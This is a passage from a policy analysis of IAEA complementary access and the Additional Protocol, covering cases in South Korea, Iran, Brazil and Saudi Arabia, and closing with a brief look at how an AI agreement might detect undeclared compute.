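Analysts then estimate how long each route would take. Specialists from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model of an undeclared plant, with standard times for processing a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might make a bomb. They also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build one. The IAEA classes a route as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if between two and five years, and long term if five years or more.

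The IAEA sets a goal for how well it should be able to detect the use of each route. The goals are higher for short routes and for routes that involve the most sensitive materials or processes, such as plutonium or enrichment. The IAEA then sets a performance target for detecting each step of a route. If the step would take place at a declared plant, inspectors can often meet the target with measurements and cameras. For undeclared steps, the agency relies on complementary access and analysis at headquarters. Finally, the group decides which activities to carry out and how often, and tries to cover several targets on one trip.

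The current version of this method is recent. By June 2025 the IAEA had applied it to 45 states, all of which had protocols and had already received the broader conclusion, the agency's most favourable finding. The agency reports that switching to this version left the expected number of field activities the same or lower in almost all of them. It was still adapting the method for other states, including those with no protocol. Because the IAEA started with the states that worry it least, their experience cannot show how well the method would expose a determined cheat.

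### What a short list is worth

The IAEA puts much effort into choosing places because random visits would probably miss the right one. Suppose a country has 2,000 factories and laboratories that could be relevant, and something is hidden at one of them. Inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 1 per cent chance of reaching it. If trade records and satellite images narrow the list to 40 places, including the right one, 20 visits give them a 50 per cent chance.

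The example is more realistic if we assume that the short list may omit the hidden laboratory and that inspectors may visit the laboratory without recognising what it does. If the list has an 80 per cent chance of including the right place, and inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of detecting the activity there, the overall chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24 per cent. With random visits, it would be 0.6 per cent.

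The numbers are invented, but they show that even a fairly unreliable list is much better than none. In this example, random visits would do as well only if the list omitted the right place 98 per cent of the time. Inspectors visiting 20 new places a year at random would need a century to visit them all.

Random visits still have the advantage that a government cannot plan around them. A government that knows what attracts the IAEA's attention can try to avoid it, for example by buying equipment in small amounts or putting a workshop in an old building. The protocol's negotiators rejected random visits, but the IAEA now regards better randomisation as important for safeguards in general.

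### The dispute over intelligence and equal treatment

When the IAEA planned its work facility by facility, two countries with similar reactors could expect similar inspections. Under a state-level approach, they may be treated differently, and some governments thought this could allow political bias. Russia led the criticism from about 2012, and countries including Brazil, Argentina and Iran shared some of its concerns. Russian diplomats also objected to the use of intelligence from other governments, which might be false or selective. They wanted any government making an accusation to do so openly and defend it before the Board.

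The IAEA replied in a 2013 report and a much longer 2014 supplement that it would plan only activities that a state's own agreements allowed, assess outside information critically and give the state a chance to explain any discrepancy. The General Conference, in which all member states sit, has welcomed these clarifications. The IAEA says its latest method doesn't change anyone's rights or obligations and allows it to treat states differently "without discrimination", because the same technical standards apply to all of them. Specialists from Russia, Brazil and other countries helped to develop the standard times.

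This is a good answer to the charge that the basic plan is politically biased. The length of a state's route to a bomb depends on its materials and skills, whatever other governments think of it. So a trusted country with an advanced nuclear industry may need more inspections than a less trusted country with almost no nuclear industry.

The objection to using intelligence is harder to answer because the record is mixed. American satellite images of North Korea's suspected waste stores in 1992 gave the IAEA a sound reason to ask for access. In March 2003, however, the agency told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Its staff could check those documents against other records, but if a government supplies only a summary and insists on secrecy, the IAEA has less to check and the accused state may not know what it has to rebut.

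Refusing all intelligence would be worse, since the IAEA has no spies of its own and intelligence services are especially good at finding hidden sites. Complementary access also limits the damage a false tip can do, because a swipe sample from the suspected building provides evidence that does not depend on the source's honesty. A false tip still subjects the building's owner to a visit and takes up a day that the inspectors could have spent elsewhere.

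### How many visits take place

Complementary access makes up a small share of the IAEA's field verifications. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* (2019) gives 140 visits in 2017 and 183 in 2018, about 5 and 6 per cent of the total. More recent public figures combine complementary access with ordinary inspections and checks of facility design.

| Year | All field verifications | Complementary access |
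|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,843 | 140 |
| 2018 | 3,011 | 183 |
| 2023 | 3,136 | Not given separately |
| 2024 | More than 3,150 | Not given separately |
| 2025 | Nearly 3,000 | Not given separately |

The 2023 total comes from the IAEA's summary of that year, and the 2024 total from its *Annual Report 2024*. The 2025 total comes from an Arabic news report, El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, which also says that the work covered more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations. Recent complementary access can't be estimated as 6 per cent of these totals, because the number of visits rose by almost a third between 2017 and 2018 alone.

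At the end of 2018, 129 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force, so 183 visits averaged about 1.4 per country. Many countries probably received none, since Australia usually receives several a year. The worldwide total also includes visits to Iran, which was applying its protocol provisionally at the time.

None of these worldwide figures separates private companies or undeclared places from nuclear sites. A visit to an unused storeroom beside a reactor counts the same as a visit to a factory that the state never reported. National records occasionally give more detail. Of the seven Australian visits listed earlier, only the one to the unnamed laser company was meant to resolve a question or inconsistency. Seven visits are too few for a worldwide estimate, but they are a reason not to assume that most of the 183 visits in 2018 were to suspicious private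 buildings.

The IAEA gives governments on its Board a yearly Safeguards Implementation Report. The public normally sees only its statement of conclusions and some background. In *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the Australian Embassy in Vienna, Australia asked the IAEA to publish those two parts of the latest report. A breakdown of visits by type of place would show how often the IAEA uses its most contested power, without needing to name any company or country.

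### The broader conclusion

A government benefits from accepting an additional protocol because the IAEA can then reach a broader conclusion about its nuclear material. If a country has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can normally conclude only that its declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the country also has an additional protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude that all its nuclear material did.

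To reach the conclusion, the agency must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material, secretly produced or processed material at a declared facility, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It also checks whether the state submitted its reports and allowed access as required. Staff must address every anomaly before reaching the conclusion, which applies to one year at a time.

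The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 70 states in 2018 and 74 in 2023. The total rose to 75 in 2024, when, according to the IAEA, Morocco received the conclusion for the first time. It was still 75 for 2025, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Another 63 states had both agreements in force but were waiting for the IAEA to complete its evaluation.

A state can be waiting for the broader conclusion without having done anything wrong. In 2023 the states still waiting included Libya, which once had a secret weapons programme, Fiji, and Azerbaijan, which had been applying a protocol since 2000. A state can also fail to receive the conclusion for reasons beyond its control. The IAEA could not reach it for Ukraine in 2025 because wartime conditions prevented inspectors from verifying some of the country's declared material, though they found nothing that raised a proliferation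 concern.

States that receive the broader conclusion can also expect fewer routine inspections. For example, once the IAEA is more confident that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant, it can check used reactor fuel less often, because the fuel would be of little use for a weapon without such a plant. In 2023 the IAEA applied this lighter system, called integrated safeguards, in 70 states for at least part of the year. Fewer inspections make a wrong conclusion more serious, because the state's declared material would also be checked less.

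The IAEA bases its conclusion that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" on having seen no indication to the contrary. The wording is firmer than that evidence, because it sounds like a fact about every building in the country. No inspectorate could establish more without searching the whole country.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

The best-known discovery connected with a protocol taking effect was in South Korea, which signed its protocol in June 1999 but did not bring it into force until 19 February 2004. Between those dates, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon secretly enriched uranium.

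They used a method called atomic vapour laser isotope separation. An operator heats uranium metal in a vacuum until it turns to vapour, then shines lasers through it. The operator tunes the lasers so that atoms of uranium-235 absorb the light and lose an electron, while atoms of uranium-238 mostly do not. An electric field then pulls the charged atoms onto a collector.

The IAEA had noticed signs of laser research at the institute. It asked to visit the laser laboratories in 2002 and 2003, but South Korea refused because its protocol was not yet in force. Inspectors had also taken swipe samples at a research reactor in Seoul in 1997, and laboratories had found traces of plutonium that the country's declarations did not explain.

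Once the protocol took effect, South Korea had 180 days to submit its first expanded declaration, which made it due on 17 August 2004. Officials said they learned of the laser experiments while collecting information for it. On 23 August the government told the IAEA, which sent inspectors within days. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, described the results to the Board that November:

- In early 2000, scientists carried out three laser enrichment experiments. They produced about 200 milligrams of uranium with an average of about 10 per cent uranium-235, and up to 77 per cent in some of it.
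- In the 1980s, the institute had made about 150 kilograms of natural uranium metal at undeclared facilities. The laser experiments used a small part of it.
- In the early 1980s, scientists had irradiated uranium in the Seoul reactor and separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium.
- Between 1979 and 1981, scientists had also tried to enrich uranium by a chemical method, with very little effect.

These amounts were far too small for a weapon. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, more than 11,000 times what the South Koreans had separated. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and the laser experiments had yielded about 20 milligrams. But the scientists had gained experience with both main routes to a bomb, and 77 per cent enrichment is not far below weapons grade.

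South Korea should have reported this work under its original safeguards agreement, since all of it involved nuclear material. The government said a small group of scientists had carried out the laser experiments without its knowledge. This may be true, but the government funded the institute, and a state is responsible for declaring nuclear material whether or not its ministers know about it.

The Board discussed the case on 26 November 2004. In summing up, its chairman said that the failures to report were a serious concern, but that the quantities were not significant, South Korea had cooperated, and there was no sign that the experiments had continued. The Board did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council.

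Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, later criticised this decision. He thought the Board should have made a formal finding of non-compliance, because leniency towards one country made it harder to be strict with others. The argument for leniency is that governments are more likely to admit past violations if they aren't punished for it. The Board could perhaps have served both aims by finding non-compliance and stating that South Korea had already corrected it. South Korea later received the broader conclusion and was among the 74 states that had it for 2023.

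### What the protocol contributed

The timing suggests that the protocol prompted the disclosure of the laser experiments. South Korea had kept inspectors away from the laser laboratories before the protocol was in force, and it reported the work six days after its first declaration was due. Preparing the declaration gave officials a reason to question the institute. Anyone there who knew about the experiments also knew that inspectors would soon be able to take swipe samples from the equipment and test them for uranium.

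The discovery of the plutonium owes less to the protocol. Inspectors had found the traces at a declared reactor in 1997, under the older agreement, and might eventually have obtained an explanation without new powers. The protocol also did not deter the laser experiments, which took place about seven months after South Korea signed it. The scientists may not have thought about the protocol, or may have expected to finish long before it took effect.

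The case is also weak evidence about undeclared private premises. The laser experiments took place at a government institute the IAEA already knew well, which ran a research reactor, so the easier access rule for nuclear sites applied. If a private company had done the same work in a rented industrial unit, officials might not have known whom to ask, and the IAEA might never have suspected anything.

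### How to interpret so few discoveries

The public record contains few other discoveries. The most important came from Iran, where the IAEA reported that complementary access in 2019 and 2020 revealed man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations. The IAEA must also have resolved many smaller questions that it never made public, about things like a missing building or a forgotten bottle of uranium in a laboratory.

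Inspectors may have found so little for several reasons, each of which would produce the same record. Most governments with protocols may have nothing to hide. Some may have considered a secret programme and decided that the risk of discovery was too high. Others may be hiding something that the IAEA has missed.

Finding no violations is more reassuring if the IAEA would have been likely to notice one. Suppose that, before any inspections, there is a 5 per cent chance that a country has a secret programme. If the IAEA would discover such a programme half the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.6 per cent. If it would discover the programme only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 4.5 per cent. The agency does not publish actual detection rates for hidden plants, and they would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many plants it has missed.

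In 2023 the IAEA evaluated how effectively it had carried out 37 of its yearly plans for individual states, and ad hoc teams of its staff reviewed the evaluations of three states. These reviews can find careless reasoning or unfinished tasks, but they can't establish whether inspectors would have recognised a well-hidden centrifuge workshop, because nobody has tested inspectors by hiding one.

There is some indirect evidence that the protocol makes cheating harder. As Carlson noted, the major violators discovered after 1997 had no protocol in force at the time, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021. A government with a secret to protect would probably avoid such an agreement. But governments also stay out for other reasons. Brazil and Argentina have no protocol, though the IAEA and an agency the two countries run jointly both inspect their declared programmes.

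This pattern also makes the low number of discoveries less impressive. If governments with something to hide tend not to join, inspectors will find little in the countries that do, however good or bad their methods are. Inspectors have therefore probably found little mainly because willing states comply. Deterrence may explain part of it, and the South Korean disclosure suggests that the prospect of a visit can change what people reveal. The record cannot rule out missed violations, particularly at private workshops that handle no nuclear material and have never attracted the IAEA's attention.

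## What happens when a state refuses or suspends access?

The IAEA cannot enter a building against a government's will. If a government refuses, the agency can argue, look for evidence elsewhere and tell other governments, as it did with North Korea in 1993. Since 2003 Iran has delayed some visits, allowed others and twice stopped applying the Additional Protocol. It now keeps inspectors out of almost all the nuclear facilities it has declared.

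### The Kalaye Electric workshop

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, where Iran was building a centrifuge enrichment plant. Engineers normally test centrifuges with uranium gas before they build a plant, and Iran had declared no such tests. The IAEA became interested in the Kalaye Electric Company, a nominally private firm with a workshop in Tehran. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that the workshop had made centrifuge components, but said nobody there had used nuclear material.

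Swipe samples could test this claim. Iran argued that it did not have to allow visits or environmental sampling at such a place until it had a protocol, which it had not yet signed. It let inspectors into part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, but allowed no samples until August. By then the inspectors could see that the building had changed considerably since March. Officials said they were converting it from a store into a laboratory.

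The samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted testing centrifuges at the workshop with uranium hexafluoride in 1999 and 2002, tests it should have reported under its safeguards agreement. It said the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported components, and the IAEA later found that the evidence tended to support this explanation for most of those particles.

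The Kalaye case is good evidence that traces of uranium can survive months of delay and building work. But it is of little use for judging the protocol's legal force, because Iran signed it only on 18 December 2003, four months after the sampling. The inspectors got their samples through persuasion and growing diplomatic pressure.

### Applying the protocol without ratifying it

Iran has never ratified its protocol but has applied it twice. According to the IAEA Director General's report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran first applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006. It stopped when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council over its earlier undeclared work.

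Iran began applying the protocol for a second time on 16 January 2016, under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. This time it used Article 17, which lets a state apply the protocol provisionally before ratifying it. Iran stopped again on 23 February 2021.

During both periods, inspectors could ask for complementary access as they would elsewhere, but Iran could end the arrangement on its own. A state that has ratified the protocol cannot leave as easily, because the text has no withdrawal clause.

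### Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan

In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The documents described nuclear weapons work, most of which Iran is thought to have stopped in 2003. Israel shared material from the archive with the IAEA, which compared it with its own information and identified several places Iran had never declared.

Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu named another site in a speech to the UN General Assembly that September. He said that a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran, had held nuclear equipment and material, and that Iran had started to empty it. Inspectors took environmental samples there in February 2019, and laboratories found particles of processed natural uranium, unlike the uranium in ordinary soil.

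Further analysis revealed particles of low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium, including some with uranium-236. These resembled those inspectors had previously found on imported centrifuge components, so the warehouse may have held contaminated equipment. Iran denied having undeclared material there and later raised the possibility of sabotage. The IAEA did not consider Iran's explanations technically credible.

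The IAEA suspected that Iran had processed and converted uranium ore at Varamin, near Tehran, until 2003, and had prepared for tests with high explosives at Marivan, near Abadeh. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to take samples at both sites. Iran refused, saying that it had no obligation to answer allegations about past activities. Satellite images had already shown work at Marivan from July 2019 that looked to the IAEA like an attempt to clean up part of the site.

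In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to give inspectors access to the two places. Director General Rafael Grossi reached an agreement in Tehran in August, and inspectors took samples at both over the following weeks. The protocol allows such a visit at 24 hours' notice, but this one had taken about seven months to arrange. Laboratories nevertheless found processed uranium in the samples from both places, about 17 years after the suspected work.

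Iran attributed the uranium at Marivan to a mine that Soviet operators once ran there. In 2023 the IAEA accepted this as a possible explanation for the particles of depleted uranium, but it still held that Iran had used the site for explosives work. It rejected Iran's explanation for Varamin.

The IAEA also had questions about Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, where it suspected that scientists had worked on a disc of uranium metal in 2003. Iran had demolished the buildings and removed soil before inspectors first visited in June 2004. Soil and vegetation samples from that visit showed no sign of nuclear material, though the IAEA warned that the demolition would make any traces very hard to detect. When the IAEA received new information about the disc years later, it did not ask for another visit because it decided that one would have no value. Demolishing a building and removing the soil may eliminate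 traces that cleaning would leave behind.

### Suspension and the finding of non-compliance

The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the protocol unless Iran received sanctions relief. Since the suspension took effect in February 2021, Iran has provided no updated declarations under the protocol and inspectors have made no complementary access visits, according to the IAEA Director General's report of 4 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. Routine inspections of declared facilities continued for another four years.

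The IAEA also kept asking about the uranium particles. In May 2025 Grossi gave the Board a full assessment of the undeclared places, and on 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Sanaa Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, notes that this was the first such finding against Iran in nearly two decades.

The Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, which was still in force, and did not rely on the protocol. It cited Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. Inspectors had collected much of the evidence through complementary access, and the Board could still use it after Iran stopped applying the protocol. Iran's decision prevented new visits under the protocol, but Iran still had to explain what inspectors had found on earlier ones.

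On the day of the vote, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors see it. Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

An older dispute had made this more likely. In 2003 Iran agreed to report any new facility as soon as it decided to build one. It stopped following this rule in February 2021, although the IAEA maintains that Iran cannot change the arrangement alone. Complementary access might also have helped to locate the plant, but it was no longer available.

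### Inspections since the attacks

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran cited safety concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

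Inspectors returned to Iran in late August, when they visited the power station at Bushehr. On 9 September Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. Iran was slow to apply it. When the IAEA gave notice of visits to undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, Iran at first let inspectors into only one, the Tehran Research Reactor. By 12 November they had visited four facilities in Tehran, and a team was on its way to Isfahan.

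Eight days later the Board adopted a resolution that asked for details of Iran's uranium stocks and called on Iran to "fully implement" the protocol without delay (IAEA 2025). The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to check the material, but Iran replied only that the complex had come under illegal attack. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and inspections stopped once more. Inspectors next visited Bushehr from 1 to 3 June.

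The Board repeated its finding of non-compliance on 10 June, in a resolution with the same title as Grossi's report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 17 June President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement. Trump announced on 8 July that the memorandum was over.

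In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement introducing the Board's next resolution, the UK government complained that Iran had since given no access to any nuclear facility. The Board adopted the resolution on 9 September by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. It reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

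According to Grossi's newest report, dated 13 November 2026 (Persian version published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, 2026), inspectors visited Bushehr in September and October but no other facility. Two days after the report, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, set two conditions for access to the damaged facilities: a permanent end to the war and the fulfilment of Iran's demands (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). At the Board's meeting on 19 November, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

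Iran has withdrawn several kinds of access, under different agreements and at different times.

| Access | Where the IAEA's right came from | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary access, including to undeclared places | The protocol, which Iran applied provisionally | None since February 2021 |
| Workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges | The 2015 nuclear deal | None since February 2021 |
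| Declared facilities damaged in June 2025 | The safeguards agreement | None since the attacks |
| Other declared facilities | The safeguards agreement | Bushehr only |

The IAEA needs complementary access to follow up signs of nuclear work at places Iran has not declared, and access to declared facilities to account for material it already knew about. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms. If the whole stock was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. The agency aims to check such material every month but has not checked this stock since June 2025.

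Losing access to declared facilities is worse when complementary access is lost too. Someone could move uranium from a declared store to a small undeclared plant, and the IAEA has no current count of Iran's centrifuges. The Cairo agreement would have solved only part of this problem, because it covered declared facilities and did not restore complementary access.

### How good are Iran's reasons?

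Iran's legal case is strongest on the protocol. Iran never ratified it, and resumed applying it in 2016 as part of the nuclear deal, which the United States later abandoned. The IAEA replies that Iran is acting contrary to resolutions of the Board and the Security Council. But the Board's November 2025 resolution "calls upon" Iran to implement the protocol, which is weaker than a duty under a treaty in force. The Security Council's resolutions on Iran lapsed under the nuclear deal and returned in September 2025, though Iran, Russia and China dispute their validity.

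The safeguards agreement, by contrast, has been in force since 1974 and has no clause that lets Iran suspend it. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and it also invoked its essential security. Grossi maintains that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances, though he accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation.

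Iran has real security concerns. Inspectors could face collapsed tunnels or unexploded bombs at a damaged plant. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, as saying that safe access is "materially impossible". A full account of where the uranium is now would also help anyone planning another strike. On 3 November Iran drew the IAEA's attention to Trump's continuing public threats against Iranian nuclear facilities. Later that month Najafi argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

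These concerns do not explain all of Iran's refusals. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not damage, and inspectors visited several of them that autumn. In early 2026 attacks reached the Bushehr site and damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, yet Iran let inspectors in that June. Iran also seems to be using access as leverage in negotiations. Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

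Iranian officials also claim that the attacks caused the alleged non-compliance. That may be true of the dispute over the bombed plants, but the Board made its original finding the day before the first attack, and that finding concerned undeclared places that the IAEA had been asking about for years.

Iran had objected to those questions from the start, because much of the information came from Israel, its enemy. Israel's motives mattered less once the inspectors found processed uranium in their own samples. Iran also argued that in 2015 the Board had closed the file on Iran's past work. Grossi answered in a letter of 13 October 2026 that the recent resolutions concern possible undeclared material the agency has identified since 2020.

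### Why Brazil and Argentina have stayed out

A state that has never accepted the Additional Protocol breaks no rule by refusing complementary access. Brazil and Argentina are notable examples because both can enrich uranium and neither is suspected of hiding a weapons programme.

Brazil's main objection is about fairness. Its 2008 national defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress towards disarmament. In this view, Brazil gave up nuclear weapons in return for a promise that the nuclear-weapon states have not kept, and those states now want it to accept more inspection.

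Brazil also wants to protect its technology. In 2004 it argued with the IAEA over an enrichment plant at Resende, where it had put panels around its centrifuges because it considered the design a commercial secret. A compromise gave inspectors a better view of the pipes and valves but still hid the centrifuges. Brazil's navy is developing a reactor for a submarine and may be reluctant to open more of its workshops to foreign inspectors.

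Argentina and Brazil also point out that they already receive two sets of inspectors. ABACC, a joint agency they created in 1991, sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentina and Argentine inspectors to Brazil, and the IAEA inspects the same facilities. Argentina has been less hostile to the protocol than Brazil but reluctant to act without its neighbour. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that, when selling enrichment technology, its members could accept a buyer's membership of such a regional system as an alternative to the protocol, which removed one incentive to sign.

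The joint agency is probably a good safeguard at declared facilities, since each country has specialists who understand the other's programme and a strong interest in detecting a diversion. It does not give inspectors a general right to visit a private workshop or an undeclared laboratory. Managed access could address many of Brazil's worries about trade secrets, but no inspection procedure can resolve the complaint about disarmament.

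### The US agreement with Saudi Arabia

American law requires a cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, before the United States can export reactors or nuclear fuel to another country. In most such agreements, the United States expects the partner to adopt the protocol. The US Energy Department announced on 22 July 2026 that it had signed one with Saudi Arabia without that expectation.

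The US-Saudi nuclear agreement would last about 30 years and let American companies build reactors in the kingdom. The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* reports that it could also allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, both of which the United Arab Emirates gave up in a similar agreement in 2009. Enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial sense. According to a government memo described by NPR in WKNO's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), the United States has no obligation to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology.

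The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol. It covers only installations under their nuclear cooperation agreement, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). It reportedly allows visits at two hours' notice, but only at declared sites.

This arrangement may give inspectors quick access to the plants that American companies help build, but it is much less useful against a hidden programme. If Saudi Arabia bought equipment elsewhere and installed it in an unreported building, the bilateral agreement would not apply there. Iraq exploited the same kind of gap before 1991.

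Grossi has defended the agreement. Saudi Arabia still has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and in 2024 it gave up an IAEA exemption that frees countries with very little nuclear material from many inspection duties. The agency could therefore inspect new Saudi reactors and, in principle, request a special inspection elsewhere.

Supporters of the US-Saudi nuclear deal also argue that an American role in the Saudi programme would give Washington some influence over it. Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn instead to China or Russia, which set different conditions. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) favours approving the agreement and taking steps to make it safer.

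Critics point out that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said Saudi Arabia would seek nuclear weapons if Iran obtained them. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, urged Congress to reject or change the US-Saudi nuclear agreement. In Newsmax's *US Removing Guardrails From Proposed Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), she warned about the precedent the agreement would set. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear specialist at Harvard, expects Iran to be less willing to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia does not have to accept them.

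The critics have the better argument about undeclared places. The supporters may be right that a stricter American offer would have sent Saudi Arabia to another supplier, but safeguards at known installations cannot replace a right to ask about unknown ones. Bunn's point also matters beyond Saudi Arabia, because the United States is asking Iran to accept a standard it has just waived for Iran's rival.

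The Trump administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 July. It takes effect unless both houses vote against it within a set period, and they would need two-thirds majorities to overcome a presidential veto. On 3 December AGSI expected it to enter into force later that month. But Trump has insisted that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel, although the agreement contains no such condition. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, could also make the agreement harder to carry out.

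### What the IAEA can do after a refusal

The IAEA can still monitor sites by satellite. Satellite images showed the traffic at the Isfahan tunnels, and in October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities. But images cannot show what a lorry is carrying or whether centrifuges are running under a roof. The agency can also use other sources, such as trade records and intelligence, and request a special inspection, though the government can refuse that too.

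The IAEA can also withhold its assurance. For 2025 it could not draw a conclusion about Iran's previously declared material, and it says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material until Iran applies the protocol again. Losing this assurance matters to a government that wants foreign investment or fewer inspections, but it is a weak penalty for one that has already lost most of its nuclear trade.

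The IAEA cannot treat a refusal as proof of a weapons programme. Grossi has reported that the agency cannot verify that Iran has diverted no material, which is different from finding that Iran has diverted some. A government may keep inspectors out because it has a secret plant or because it fears another air raid.

The Board can go further by declaring a state in non-compliance and reporting it to the Security Council. Under the IAEA's statute, it can also cut off technical assistance and suspend the state's membership privileges. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all countries. After the Board's report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop enrichment and cooperate with inspectors, then imposed several rounds of sanctions. Iran did not apply the protocol again for almost ten years, until it received sanctions relief under the 2015 deal.

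The Council is unlikely to do as much now. Russia and China voted against the September 2026 referral, and either can veto a new resolution. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Formal pressure can also reduce access. Iran stopped applying the protocol after the 2006 referral and ended the Cairo agreement after the November 2025 resolution. But it opened Varamin and Marivan about two months after the Board's June 2020 resolution, when it still had an interest in preserving what remained of the nuclear deal. Pressure seems to work better when the government also gains from allowing the visit.

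Grossi has recently tried a more gradual approach. His November report encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). He has also suggested revising the Cairo procedures to deal with the damaged facilities. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but promised to resume safeguards in full when conditions allowed (The New Indian Express, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

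Even if inspectors return, they will not recover all the information they have missed. They could weigh the remaining uranium and compare it with the 2025 figures, but the attacks may have destroyed or buried some of it. If the totals differed, inspectors would have to work out how much had been lost in the rubble and how much someone had taken.

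## Would an AI agreement need to search for undeclared compute?

Under an agreement to limit large AI training runs, inspectors could monitor every reported data centre and still miss an unreported one, as the IAEA missed Iraq's hidden nuclear sites. Negotiators would probably define the limits in terms of compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute is harder to hide than data or algorithms because the chips that train a model can fill a building, while its code fits on a small disk.

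*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed, divides the inspectors' work into two tasks, checking that declared uses of compute are what the owner claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. An owner could misuse chips it had reported, so inspectors must account for how it uses them. It could also use chips it had never reported, either in a hidden part of a known data centre or somewhere else. A cheat would choose the method least likely to be discovered, so even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if an undeclared one were easy to run.

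How hard the search would be depends on where governments set the threshold. Baker and colleagues consider activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checking smaller ones could intrude on ordinary computers. They suggest governments might choose a much higher threshold, such as hundreds of thousands of chips. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored groups of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous.

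### Which work needs chips in one place?

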